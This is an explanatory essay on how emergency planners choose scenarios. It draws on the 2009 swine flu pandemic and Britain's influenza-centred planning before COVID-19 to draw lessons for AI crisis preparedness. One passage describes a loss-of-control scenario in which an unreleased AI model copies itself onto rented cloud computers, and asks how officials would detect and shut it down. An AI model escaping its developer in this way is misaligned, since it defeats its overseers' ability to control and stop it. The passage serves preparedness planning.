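# When Crisis Planning Prepares for the Wrong Scenario: Pandemic and Nuclear Precedents and Their Lessons for AI

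## How institutions plan around a chosen scenario

Emergency planning means deciding, before a disaster, who will do what when one comes. Governments, hospitals, power companies and international agencies all do it, and most start by imagining a particular emergency, called the planning scenario. It may be a river flood of a certain height, a strain of influenza that infects half the population, or a missile attack. Planners then base plans, budgets, exercises and legal rules on that scenario.

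Institutions sometimes plan for one emergency and face another. British officials ranked influenza as the country's gravest civil emergency risk from 2005 onwards, but in 2020 they faced a coronavirus pandemic. International inspectors monitored the nuclear sites that governments had declared and missed work at hidden ones. Officers using radars and satellites to detect a surprise attack had to judge warnings of attacks that were not happening. Governments are now choosing scenarios for emergencies involving artificial intelligence (AI), with much less experience to draw on.

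### Why planners use scenarios

Crisis planners need specific numbers, which they get from a scenario describing a particular event. A purchasing officer must know how many doses of vaccine to order, and an engineer must know how high to build a wall.

Institutions also have to justify their budgets. A finance ministry choosing between flood defences and hospital beds wants to compare the two dangers on the same scale. British planners do this with the reasonable worst-case scenario, a challenging but plausible version of a risk used as a basis for planning, not as a forecast. Officials in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, explained in a method note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that if every department describes its risk at a similar level of severity, nobody compares the best case for one danger with the worst case for another.

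Exercises need a story because participants can usefully argue about a specific decision, such as whether to close the schools on Tuesday, but not about "an emergency" in general. Organisers in the United States can use the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *HSEEP Situation Manual Template* (2020), which has blank spaces for the date and time of each event.

Limited resources keep the number of scenarios small. The inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) records a defence of the British practice by Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020. Hammond told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. The system relied on adapting its abilities quickly once events began. This is a serious defence, but it holds only if what planners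 build for one scenario can be adapted to another.

### From scenario to readiness

Planners prepare for an imagined event in six steps. They choose the scenario, estimate its likelihood and impact, work out what stocks, powers and staff they would need, set triggers, rehearse, and revise. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call the general pattern "predict-then-act", in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those with the highest expected harm.

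An institution's choice of scenarios determines much of what it prepares for. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security built a national preparedness goal from fifteen scenarios. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, traced the process in *Homeland Security* (2005). Twelve of the scenarios were terrorist attacks; the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The White House council that wrote them left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it considered the response to them well developed and tested. It also left out events that would need only some of the abilities that a listed scenario already required. Both reasons are reasonable, but each depends on a judgement about existing readiness that could be wrong.

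Institutions usually choose a scenario before they estimate its likelihood and impact. For the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), officials drafted each scenario, then scored its likelihood over the next five years and its impact, each from 1 to 5. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood scale for national risks in general, on which a chance below 0.2% scores 1 and a chance above 25% scores 5. Assessors look only two years ahead for malicious acts because those threats change faster. Each score applies only to the scenario as drafted, so a low score for one version of an event does not show that similar versions would also score low.

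Readers of a risk assessment can easily attach a probability to the wrong event. In 2018 officials briefed the incoming British health secretary that a pandemic had a 3% chance of occurring in any year, a figure they took from the three pandemics of the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people. Over five years a 3% yearly chance compounds to about 14%, which would score 4 on today's scale. But the 3% referred to any pandemic and the deaths to a very severe one, so a hurried reader could have concluded that there was a 3% yearly chance of 750,000 deaths. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British method in 2021, advised against making likelihood the main driver of priorities because it can be difficult to assess with high confidence across every risk, and Hallett agreed.

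Planners then work out what the scenario would require. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a guide for state and local planners, uses the example of a large evacuation. Cars will run out of fuel, so someone must find a refuelling site, a supplier and a way to pump, and someone else must direct traffic and collect stalled vehicles. The Department of Homeland Security did this on a national scale. Its staff listed the tasks each of the fifteen scenarios would require, merged the duplicates into a list of more than 1,600, picked out about 300 as critical, and grouped those under 36 capabilities. For instance, the influenza scenario led to the task of immunising people, which in turn led to a capability to get preventive treatment to a whole affected population in time.

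Hallett found that Britain's risk assessments were too weakly connected to its means of dealing with those risks, such as testing and contact tracing. She also wants planners to recalculate risks based on the capabilities a country already has, since a country that can trace infections at scale faces less danger from the same virus.

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a response. It might be a river level, a declared pandemic phase or, for AI, a test result showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold. FEMA asks planners to mark the points on a timeline where leaders will have to make decisions, and to write down the triggers for any exceptional measure. This saves officials from arguing during a crisis about when to act, but a crisis that doesn't meet the chosen condition won't set off the response.

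After writing a plan, institutions rehearse and revise it. In FEMA's exercise programme, evaluators record strengths and weaknesses in an after-action report, and the participating organisations then correct their plans. An exercise that follows the planning scenario is a good way to test whether people can carry out the plan, but it reveals little about whether the planners chose the right scenario, because every player has already accepted it. FEMA's guide therefore suggests trying a plan against events of different types and sizes.

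### Five assumptions inside a plan

FEMA uses "assumption" to mean something that planners accept as true because they do not yet have the facts. Before a flood, they assume where the water will overflow, how much land it will cover and how fast it will rise. When a real flood begins, they replace these assumptions with measurements. This is easy while an assumption exists only in a document, but much harder once someone has built concrete structures, bought millions of doses or passed a law based on it.

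Engineers in a riverside town, for example, might choose a scenario in which rain in the hills raises the river by four metres over two days. They would build a wall slightly higher than that and install a gauge upstream. When the gauge reads three metres, a siren would sound and buses would take residents out along the valley road.

The town has assumed that the river will cause the flood. If a cloudburst overwhelms the drains instead, the wall will trap the water inside the town. When people cause an emergency, planners also have to make assumptions about who those people are, whether a government or a private network, and whether they mean harm.

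The height of a flood wall depends on an assumption about how severe floods will be. If the river rises above the wall, it floods the land behind it, where families may have moved because they trusted the wall. Nuclear regulators set a similar limit with the design-basis accident, which a plant must be able to withstand. They call anything worse "beyond design basis".

When an institution plans around one scenario, it also decides what to monitor, and it can miss a threat that develops elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced this difficulty with its safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that states are not using nuclear material for weapons. Its founders designed safeguards to detect diversion, the removal of nuclear material from declared peaceful use, but accounts of declared material are a weak guide to material that a state never declared.

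The siren depends on an assumption about what should trigger action. Three metres at the gauge is a sensible trigger for a slow river flood, but it doesn't work for a cloudburst over the town. Driftwood jammed beneath the gauge might also push the reading up on a dry day and cause a false alarm. Raising the threshold to four metres would reduce false alarms but leave the town less time to evacuate in a real flood.

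Last, the town has made an assumption about what response is possible. Evacuating by bus along the valley road suits a flood that takes two days to arrive. In a flash flood, the road may be underwater before residents can leave, and they would be safer going upstairs. Planners can also assume that too little is possible. Hallett criticises British officials for treating mass illness in a pandemic as inevitable and giving little thought to stopping the spread.

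Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other four hold. A town may be right about the river, the height and the buses, but people may still die because the gauge was in the wrong place.

### Four failures that people confuse

After a disaster, people often complain that nobody planned for it. The complaint can mean four different things, each with a different remedy.

Writers on risk call a catastrophe without precedent and beyond reasonable foresight a "black swan". Several witnesses and government departments applied the term to COVID-19, but Hallett rejected it because two earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS, had made a larger one foreseeable. Two of her expert witnesses, David Alexander and Bruce Mann, went further, saying that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form. Surprises do occur, as the former minister Oliver Letwin told her. But officials have an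 interest in calling an event unforeseeable, so the claim is worth checking against what their own advisers had written beforehand.

More often, planners had imagined the event but left it out of their plans because they thought it too unlikely, believed another scenario covered it, or had assigned it to someone else. They needed a different rule for deciding which events to include, rather than more imagination.

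A plan can also fail in practice. When Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in August 2005, a major hurricane was already among the fifteen national scenarios. In its work on the aftermath, GAO stressed cooperation between agencies and realistic exercises, and repeated one participant's remark that the aftermath of a disaster "is no time to be exchanging business cards". Training and practice are the remedy for this kind of failure. But Katrina is not a clear example of it, because federal priorities were also in dispute. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported that the Department of Homeland Security agreed only that year, after complaints from police, fire and medical services, to shift its emphasis from preventing terrorist attacks to preparing for all hazards. Nextgov expected a long debate over whether the earlier policy had helped or hindered those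 who responded to the storm.

Finally, planners can anticipate the right kind of event but misjudge its size. The 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than the one governments had prepared for, and the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima was higher than the plant's defences could stop. Planners lacked a response that they could scale down for the pandemic and up for the tsunami.

### When preparation for one event serves another

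In all these cases, whether preparing for one scenario helps or hinders the response to another depends partly on how an institution organises its work. Threat-specific planning means preparing separately for each named danger. All-hazards planning means preparing the functions that most emergencies need, such as communication, command and medical care. For example, floods, wildfires and chemical spills can all force people out of their homes and into shelters. In capability-based planning, an organisation uses many varied scenarios to work out what it must be able to do, then invests in the abilities that serve many of them or that nothing can replace.

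GAO reviewed the 36 American emergency capabilities and judged that 30 applied to both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. The main exception was prevention, because intelligence work may stop a bombing but no one can stop a hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues are less hopeful, arguing that capabilities designed for a specific scenario rarely generalise well.

The two positions are closer than they look. GAO's analysts compared broad categories, such as search and rescue, rather than the performance of actual teams. They noted that without common standards it was hard to tell how federal grants had affected performance. A rescue team trained for bombings can probably dig people out after an earthquake, but a vaccine against one strain of influenza does nothing against a coronavirus. Preparations for different crises overlap less as planners move from general functions to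 particular stockpiles, sensors and triggers, which a detailed scenario helps them specify.

Preparation can also make matters worse. It uses up money and attention. State and local officials told GAO that federal grants leaned too heavily towards terrorism, and they tried to buy equipment that would also be useful in ordinary disasters. Preparation can also reassure officials that they have covered a whole class of dangers when they have covered only one of them. And an existing trigger or contract can commit an institution to a response that the actual event does not call for.

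These choices now face AI crisis bodies, the public or international institutions with a role in detecting, judging or responding to an AI emergency. One scenario they consider is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers officials would need to have it shut down. Some of the answers would also be useful in other scenarios. For example, a power to make a cloud company cut off a customer would help against criminals running an AI-assisted cyberattack from rented machines. But if the criminals were using a model that anyone can download, an alarm that sounds only when a model's files leave the developer's network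 would not detect the attack.

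## Commitments sized to a severe strain: the 2009 swine flu pandemic

In April 2009, a new influenza virus was spreading from person to person. Governments had spent years preparing for this kind of emergency, and about three-quarters of the world's countries had a pandemic plan, but planners had mostly been thinking of a far deadlier virus.

### Planning for bird flu

The deadlier virus was H5N1, an avian influenza strain that first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997. About 60% of people with confirmed infections died, but the virus seldom passed from birds to people and even less often between people. The World Health Organization (WHO) later convened a committee of outside experts under the American public health scholar Harvey Fineberg to review the response to the 2009 pandemic. In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the committee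 traced two planning assumptions to H5N1: that a pandemic would kill many people, and that health workers might be able to stop it at its source.

The second assumption depended on H5N1 spreading poorly between people, which made it look containable, but a virus must spread well between people to cause a pandemic. Planners hoped to act in the short interval as the virus went from spreading poorly to spreading well. Modelling studies published in 2005 suggested that they could, if responders found the first cases quickly, isolated patients and gave out antiviral drugs on a large scale. Responders would have three weeks at most. Roche donated a stockpile of its antiviral drug Tamiflu, and WHO rehearsed sending it to the site of an outbreak.

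British planners had similar expectations. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the independent review commissioned by the UK's four health ministers, describes a 2007 national plan written mainly with avian influenza in mind. Its planning figures ranged from 55,500 to 750,000 deaths. Officials thought the virus would most likely emerge in South-East Asia, the Middle East or Africa and might take two to four weeks to reach Britain.

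H1N1, the swine flu virus, fit neither assumption. Laboratories confirmed cases in Mexico and the United States on 23 April 2009, and Britain confirmed its first two on 27 April. That day WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said containment was not feasible. Over the following months it became clear that the vast majority of patients did not need hospital treatment.

WHO could still use the stockpile, though it was meant for a different scenario, because the drugs worked against H1N1 as well as H5N1. Roche had donated them for a containment operation, so the company had to agree to new terms before WHO could send them anywhere else. WHO then shipped them to Mexico and 71 poorer countries, and the last consignment arrived on 25 May.

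In Britain a "containment phase" lasted until 2 July. Health workers swabbed suspected cases, traced their contacts and gave antiviral drugs to pupils at affected schools. The aim was to slow the virus and learn about it, and nobody expected to stop it. Hine found that the phase took more time and staff than planned, and that public health workers in the worst-hit areas sometimes thought the national policy wrong for their patients. For several weeks staff also met flights from Mexico to reassure travellers, with no real benefit to public health.

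### Phases that measured spread

WHO tracked the approach of a pandemic through six numbered phases, defined by how a virus spread, so a mild virus could reach Phase 6 just as a lethal one could. In the first three phases, an influenza virus circulated in animals and infected people at most occasionally. Phase 4 meant that a new virus could sustain outbreaks in a human community, Phase 5 that it had done so in two countries in one WHO region, and Phase 6 that it had also done so in a second region. WHO moved to Phase 4 on 27 April, to Phase 5 two days later and to Phase 6, a declared pandemic, on 11 June.

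National plans relied on these numbers. Phase 6 activated Britain's advance contracts for vaccine, although the phases measured how widely the virus had spread and the vaccine's value depended on how many people the virus would kill. The phases were also a poor guide to events inside the country. British planners had expected no cases at home until about Phase 6, but the first appeared on the day Phase 4 began. By late June, services in London, Birmingham and Glasgow were under considerable pressure, while Wales and Northern Ireland had seen little of the virus.

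Adding severity to the trigger would have been difficult, because nobody could measure it in time. On 27 April officials in London heard of 149 deaths among 878 reported cases in Mexico. Those figures implied a death rate of 17%, though laboratories had confirmed only 18 of the deaths as H1N1. The count left out the mild cases, since many infected people had few or no symptoms. On 19 May British advisers thought the rate was probably near the lower end of a range from 0.2% to 1.4%. By September they had cut their worst-case rate to 0.1%. But a vaccine takes four to six months to produce, so ministers who wanted one for the winter had to order it by early summer.

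Fineberg's committee recommended fewer phases, perhaps three, and a separate measure of severity based on hospital admissions, deaths and pressure on health services. It wanted WHO and governments to practise measuring severity on ordinary influenza every year, so they would have a tested method when the next pandemic began.

### The dispute over the definition

Some critics suspected that WHO had lowered the threshold for declaring a pandemic in 2009 to enrich vaccine makers. They had some evidence that the threshold had been lowered. In its 1999 plan, WHO tied the declaration of a pandemic to signs that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 plan listed severity among the factors that might distinguish one phase from another, and the 2009 plan kept severity separate from the phases altogether. On 4 May 2009, a WHO web page still described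 pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the passage later that day without marking the change.

The committee concluded that WHO could reasonably deny having changed its definition, because none of the three plans had made severity a formal requirement. WHO had also spent 17 months revising the 2009 plan and had invited public comments on a draft in late 2008, before anyone had detected the new virus, which is good evidence against a last-minute change. The committee was more generous to WHO about the wording, since the 1999 text reads much like a severity condition. Still, it is normal to define a pandemic by its spread. The epidemiological dictionary that *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* quotes mentions wide spread across borders, usually affecting many people, but not severity.

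The committee investigated the charge of corruption by questioning WHO staff, government officials and vaccine makers, hearing critics such as the British MP Paul Flynn, and reading WHO's internal documents. It found no evidence of malfeasance, and none that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. WHO did not declare Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to trigger vaccine contracts.

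But WHO had given people reason to suspect it. It kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret until August 2010, when it disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. It had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone. WHO had also convened the review that cleared it, although the reviewers criticised it sharply on other matters. Their finding deserves weight, but interviews and documents cannot rule out every private influence.

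### Buying 132 million doses

Manufacturers can start making a pandemic vaccine only after scientists have isolated the strain, and by then other countries might have bought the supply if a country has no contract. Britain therefore signed advance contracts with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter Healthcare in 2007. Once WHO declared Phase 6, ministers could buy between 30 million and 132 million doses. The upper figure was enough for two doses for everyone in the country, plus some wastage.

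Ministers chose the upper figure. On 11 May 2009 they agreed to buy early vaccine for 45% of the population, and three days later the health secretary, Alan Johnson, told Parliament that he intended to cover everyone. Ministers confirmed full coverage on 17 June, after WHO had declared the pandemic. Their scientific advice on coverage dated from October 2007 and concerned a stockpile against H5N1. According to Hine, neither of the two main expert committees explicitly reconsidered coverage for H1N1. She heard that a fresh discussion would probably have produced the same answer, because so little was certain. Ministers told her that full coverage was the only decision they had felt comfortable making.

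Accounts of the purchase contain several dose figures, which count different things.

| Date | Doses | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | 30 to 132 million | The range Britain could buy under the advance contracts |
| May 2009 | Up to 90 million | Early vaccine that Britain sought from both companies before Phase 6 |
| June 2009 | 132 million | Orders with both companies after Phase 6 |
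| July 2009 | 90 million | GSK's vaccine alone, after an extra order of 30 million |
| April 2010 | Just under 35 million | GSK doses that Britain agreed to take in the end |

The two figures of 90 million are unrelated. Hine writes in her timeline that the May agreements were signed, but in her chapter on vaccine she writes that talks were still going on when WHO declared the pandemic. Either way, Britain bought no vaccine under those agreements. The July figure implies that GSK's original share was 60 million doses and Baxter's 72 million. The extra 30 million doses brought orders on paper to 162 million, but ministers meant the extra doses to cover a shortfall in production.

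Britain soon needed far fewer doses. In October 2009 expert advisers concluded that one dose of GSK's vaccine was generally enough for people aged ten and over. The first priority groups included 13 million people, and officials hoped three-quarters would accept vaccination, which would require about 10 million doses at one each. Ministers later added children under five, but their advisers saw no scientific case for vaccinating other healthy people.

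When Baxter and the health department amended their contract in 2009, Baxter accepted a break clause, which allowed the buyer to stop further deliveries. The department used it in December to end supply from 28 February 2010. GSK had refused a break clause, so ministers had to negotiate an exit from its contract and reached a settlement only in April. By then they had decided to keep 15 million doses as a strategic reserve, so at least that many were left over.

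Preparedness cost £655 million and the response £587 million, about £1.24 billion in all. Much of this went on things other than surplus vaccine, including antiviral drugs, face masks and stockpiles for a future pandemic.

By 18 March 2010 officials knew of 457 swine flu deaths in the UK. Such counts leave out people who died without a test, and *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* warns against comparing them with the much more inclusive estimates for earlier pandemics. *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* avoids this problem by applying one statistical method to pandemic and seasonal influenza in the Netherlands. It attributes 612 deaths to the pandemic, against 1,956 in an average season. But among children under five it estimates 77 deaths, against 16. Because the victims were younger, the pandemic led to almost as many lost years of life as seasonal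 influenza.

### When a worst case becomes a forecast

Hine called the British response "proportionate and effective". She based this judgment on more than 700 documents and almost 100 interviews, many of them with people who had run the response. She deliberately made little use of hindsight.

She was less satisfied with the use of worst cases. In July 2009 England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, cited a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. Advisers had assumed that 30% of the population, or 19 million people, would fall ill and up to 0.35% of them would die. The figure produced alarming headlines, although Britain had recorded only ten deaths by 6 July. The worst case fell to 19,000 in September because of a lower death rate, and in October the advisers cut it to 1,000 further deaths.

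People took these planning figures for predictions, even though officials said they were not. Hine also noted that each number in the scenario was a reasonable worst case by itself, but that the combination was much less likely. If there were a one-in-ten chance of so many people falling ill and, independently, a one-in-ten chance of such a high death rate, the chance of both would be one in a hundred.

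Hine heard that officials had at times seemed to fit the response to the plan rather than to the virus. She recommended that ministers decide openly and early in a pandemic whether to prepare for the worst case, or to prepare for the most likely case and watch for changes. She also asked for more flexible triggers in the next national plan, which became the 2011 influenza strategy that Britain still had when COVID-19 arrived.

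### The case for buying too much

Preparing for H5N1 helped in 2009. European regulators already allowed companies to seek approval for a "mock-up" vaccine, which contains a stand-in strain until the pandemic one is known. GSK and Baxter had tested theirs with H5N1, so extensive safety data existed before H1N1 appeared. Britain began vaccinating on 21 October, six months after the first confirmed cases. It was the first time the country had a vaccine specific to a pandemic virus while that virus was still causing illness. Of the 457 known deaths, 320 came after 29 October, so the vaccine arrived early enough to prevent deaths, though nobody can say how many it prevented.

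The financial defence is that buying too much costs less than buying too little. In their business case, British officials valued a life saved at £1.6 million. At that rate, spending £1.24 billion is worthwhile if it saves about 780 lives, before counting avoided illness. If the same preparations would save 10,000 lives in a severe pandemic, they would be worth buying if the chance of one were at least 8%.

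This is a strong argument for paying to be able to vaccinate everyone, but a weaker one for signing a contract without a break clause. A government with only two possible suppliers may still have to accept poor terms. The argument also leaves out harm from the vaccine itself. In 2010, doctors in Finland and Sweden began reporting narcolepsy, a chronic sleep disorder, in young people who had received GSK's vaccine, and later studies confirmed a raised risk.

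The United States had faced similar consequences in 1976. That February, a swine influenza virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected others. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American. The virus never spread beyond the base, but the campaign went ahead in October. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped it because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

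Three decades before he chaired WHO's committee, Fineberg studied the 1976 campaign with the political scientist Richard Neustadt. They argued that officials should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. British ministers came closer to this in 2009. They ordered enough vaccine for everyone, but vaccinated one priority group at a time and stopped when the evidence no longer supported going further.

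### A new alert level

WHO's phases came from its guidance to governments and had no legal force. The declaration with a legal basis in 2009 was the "public health emergency of international concern", which the director-general can declare under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on the spread of disease. Amendments in force since September 2025 add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". A disease qualifies if it has spread widely between and within countries, exceeded the capacity of health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The United States rejected the amendments, so they do not bind it.

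This definition covers more than geography, and H1N1 as doctors understood it by the end of 2009 would probably not have met it. But a high risk is enough for a declaration, and a director-general could reasonably have concluded from the reports from Mexico in late April that the risk was high. Officials will still have to make that judgement before anyone has counted the mild cases.

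## One scenario standing for all pandemics: influenza plans and COVID-19

After the mild pandemic of 2009, British officials wrote a new influenza strategy and kept influenza at the top of the national risk assessment. They were still relying on both in January 2020, when reports of a new coronavirus arrived from China. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026).

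Britain's pandemic planning is better documented than any other country's. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry can compel people to testify and hand over documents, and its first report drew on more than 18,000 documents and 68 witnesses. Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

### Two scenarios and the gap between them

Before 2020, British risk assessors used two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease, one for an influenza pandemic and one for an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new or newly spreading infection other than influenza.

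| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million (half) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million (half) | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 version, the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the emerging disease scenario. Influenza reached half the country and killed 2.5% of those who fell ill. The emerging disease killed about 9% of the people who caught it but reached very few. Neither scenario described a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

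COVID-19 killed about a thousand times as many people as would have died in the emerging disease scenario, and about a quarter as many as in the influenza one. The second comparison is rough, because the influenza figure was for a pandemic without countermeasures, while the COVID-19 deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines. Still, British planners had imagined a disaster at least as large as COVID-19, though they were mistaken about how they would respond to it.

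The emerging disease scenario was based on SARS, the coronavirus that spread through several countries in 2002 and 2003. Britain investigated 368 suspected cases and confirmed one, and that patient infected nobody else. In February 2013 the health department's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens said another such event was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The department still built its scenario on SARS alone. Hallett calls this a significant error, because it conveyed to everyone who used the assessment that a disease other than influenza would not spread far enough to cause a pandemic.

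Officials had two main rules for choosing scenarios. A risk had to be likely enough, and the scenario had to represent others of its kind. The gap came from the second rule, because officials assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. The first rule can't explain it. The threshold in 2014 and 2016 was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, and few experts would have put a coronavirus pandemic below that after SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus identified in 2012.

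The assessments also gave readers false comfort about SARS itself. Editions between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan but never received one. She obtained only one health agency's 2003 interim plan and a 2014 internal document on MERS, and she doubts that a national plan ever existed.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and could have assessed the risk differently. Scottish officials took the UK assessment and replaced its population figures with Scottish ones. The Welsh government relied on the UK assessment, and Northern Ireland followed the UK method. All four governments therefore used the same scenario and missed a chance to catch each other's mistakes.

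### What a 3% yearly chance means

The 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, which made the danger look remote. But a 97% chance of avoiding a pandemic each year means only about a 74% chance (0.97^10) of avoiding one for ten years running. The chance of at least one pandemic is therefore about 26% over a decade and 60% over thirty years.

This calculation assumes that years are independent and the rate is constant, and it estimates that rate from only three events, almost certainly the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. Such a count can't be used to estimate how likely a pandemic of another disease is. It also leaves out HIV, which spread around the world in the same century.

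The UK Government now counts six major pandemics since 1900 and describes HIV as one. Six in about 126 years is a rate of 4.8% a year, or a 39% chance in any decade. That estimate is crude too, but on either figure a civil servant should have expected to see a pandemic during their career.

### What the influenza scenario left out

Hallett found five flaws in the risk assessments. Officials relied on a single scenario. They planned for the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread, paid too little attention to how one emergency sets off others, and neglected long-term risks and vulnerable people. They also failed to connect the risks to what the country could do about them.

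The neglect of prevention began with a reasonable choice to estimate the influenza death toll without countermeasures, because their effect would depend on the virus. But planners then treated that death toll as unavoidable. Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, called this a failure of "doctrine", and his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, "half" agreed. He thought officials had paid too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

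In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, that departments used the national assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but less consistently to prevent them. He made the same point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and later told Hallett that he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

For the emerging disease, planners assumed the opposite, that health workers would trace the contacts of each case and end the outbreak. Britain therefore had a method for stopping a disease, but had planned to use it in a scenario that required very little contact tracing. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, NHS England set up four centres for dangerous airborne infections, with two beds each. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for disease control, regarded a few hundred cases as "large scale".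 Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, said that nobody had planned for the agency to test or trace on a mass scale, and that it had taken no steps to expand laboratory capacity quickly.

The consequences of this became clear within weeks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* in November 2026. According to a summary in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, British scientists had a reliable test in January 2020, but by March the country had to halt widespread community testing because it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity. Ministers then had little data on how fast the virus was spreading.

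Testing mattered more for COVID-19 than it had for SARS because many people with COVID-19 infected others before they felt ill, or without ever feeling ill. People with SARS were most infectious when seriously ill, so health workers could often isolate them in time. Airport temperature checks miss infected people who feel well, and so does advice to stay at home when sick. The influenza strategy included that advice and encouraged everyone who felt well to carry on as normal.

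Planners had not expected to restrict daily life, so they had not worked out what effects restrictions would have. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic preparedness noted that national output had fallen by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. It called the lack of any risk assessment for such measures a significant gap. Assessors had also defined vulnerable people mainly by age and medical condition, so they overlooked many who would be at risk because of poverty or the restrictions themselves.

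Treasury witnesses defended the lack of an economic plan. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that no Western treasury, as far as he knew, had planned for a whole population staying at home for months. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, said her department lacked the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency. Richard Hughes, who chaired the independent Office for Budget Responsibility when he testified, disagreed in part, saying that forecasters may not know when a catastrophe will come but can anticipate its broad effects. Hughes is more convincing on lockdowns, because the Treasury did not need to know which virus was coming to estimate how many people could not work from home or what it would cost to pay them for a month.

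### The 2011 strategy

The *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, which the health department published in November 2011, was the only pandemic strategy that covered the whole country. Hallett finds nothing wrong with its aims, which were to limit the harm to health, society and the economy, and to keep the public's trust. The strategy promised a response in proportion to the danger, as the Hine review had recommended.

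Under their planning figures, half the population would have symptoms and, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. For the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020, that comes to 837,500 deaths. Officials aimed to be able to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Before 2020, calling the country well prepared meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

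The department's planners thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, abroad or on arrival in Britain. They considered measures to slow its spread but doubted these would gain much time. They did not discuss suppression, which means restricting contact enough to make infections fall. They expected people to follow official advice voluntarily and reserved legal compulsion for extreme circumstances. Hancock said this was a deliberate policy, which ministers had confirmed as recently as 2017.

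Officials believed they could adapt the strategy to other diseases, naming SARS as an example, and summed up the idea as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But the strategy gave them little to adapt. Its table of "proportionate" responses to mild, moderate and severe outbreaks mostly described what hospitals and the public should expect, and included little about what anyone should do. Hallett wanted planners to start with a range of possible diseases, killing anywhere from 0.01% to more than 10% of patients, and to set out the available measures for each, with their likely effects and side effects.

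Nobody revised the strategy after 2011. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", but they had only minor changes in mind. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers dropped the strategy, which Hancock called "woefully inadequate". Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that lockdown was improvised, with no guidelines on when to use it and no clear expectation of what it would achieve.

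Ministers abandoned the strategy, so nobody knows how it would have performed. People who argue that governments should never impose lockdowns could regard its presumption against compulsion as a strength. Hallett accepts that a lockdown should be a last resort, but she faults officials for not having thought about when one might be necessary or what could make it unnecessary. That criticism holds whichever side is right about lockdowns.

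Hancock also told the inquiry that expecting influenza was a smaller mistake than failing to plan for prevention. He had an interest in saying so, since he had been responsible for the strategy for eighteen months and Hallett partly blames him for it. But American planning gives his argument some support. The United States also prepared mainly for influenza, under a national strategy that President George W. Bush announced in 2005. In 2007, however, its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidance on slowing an influenza pandemic by closing schools and keeping people apart, with stronger measures for deadlier viruses. So planning for influenza did not require giving up on stopping the spread.

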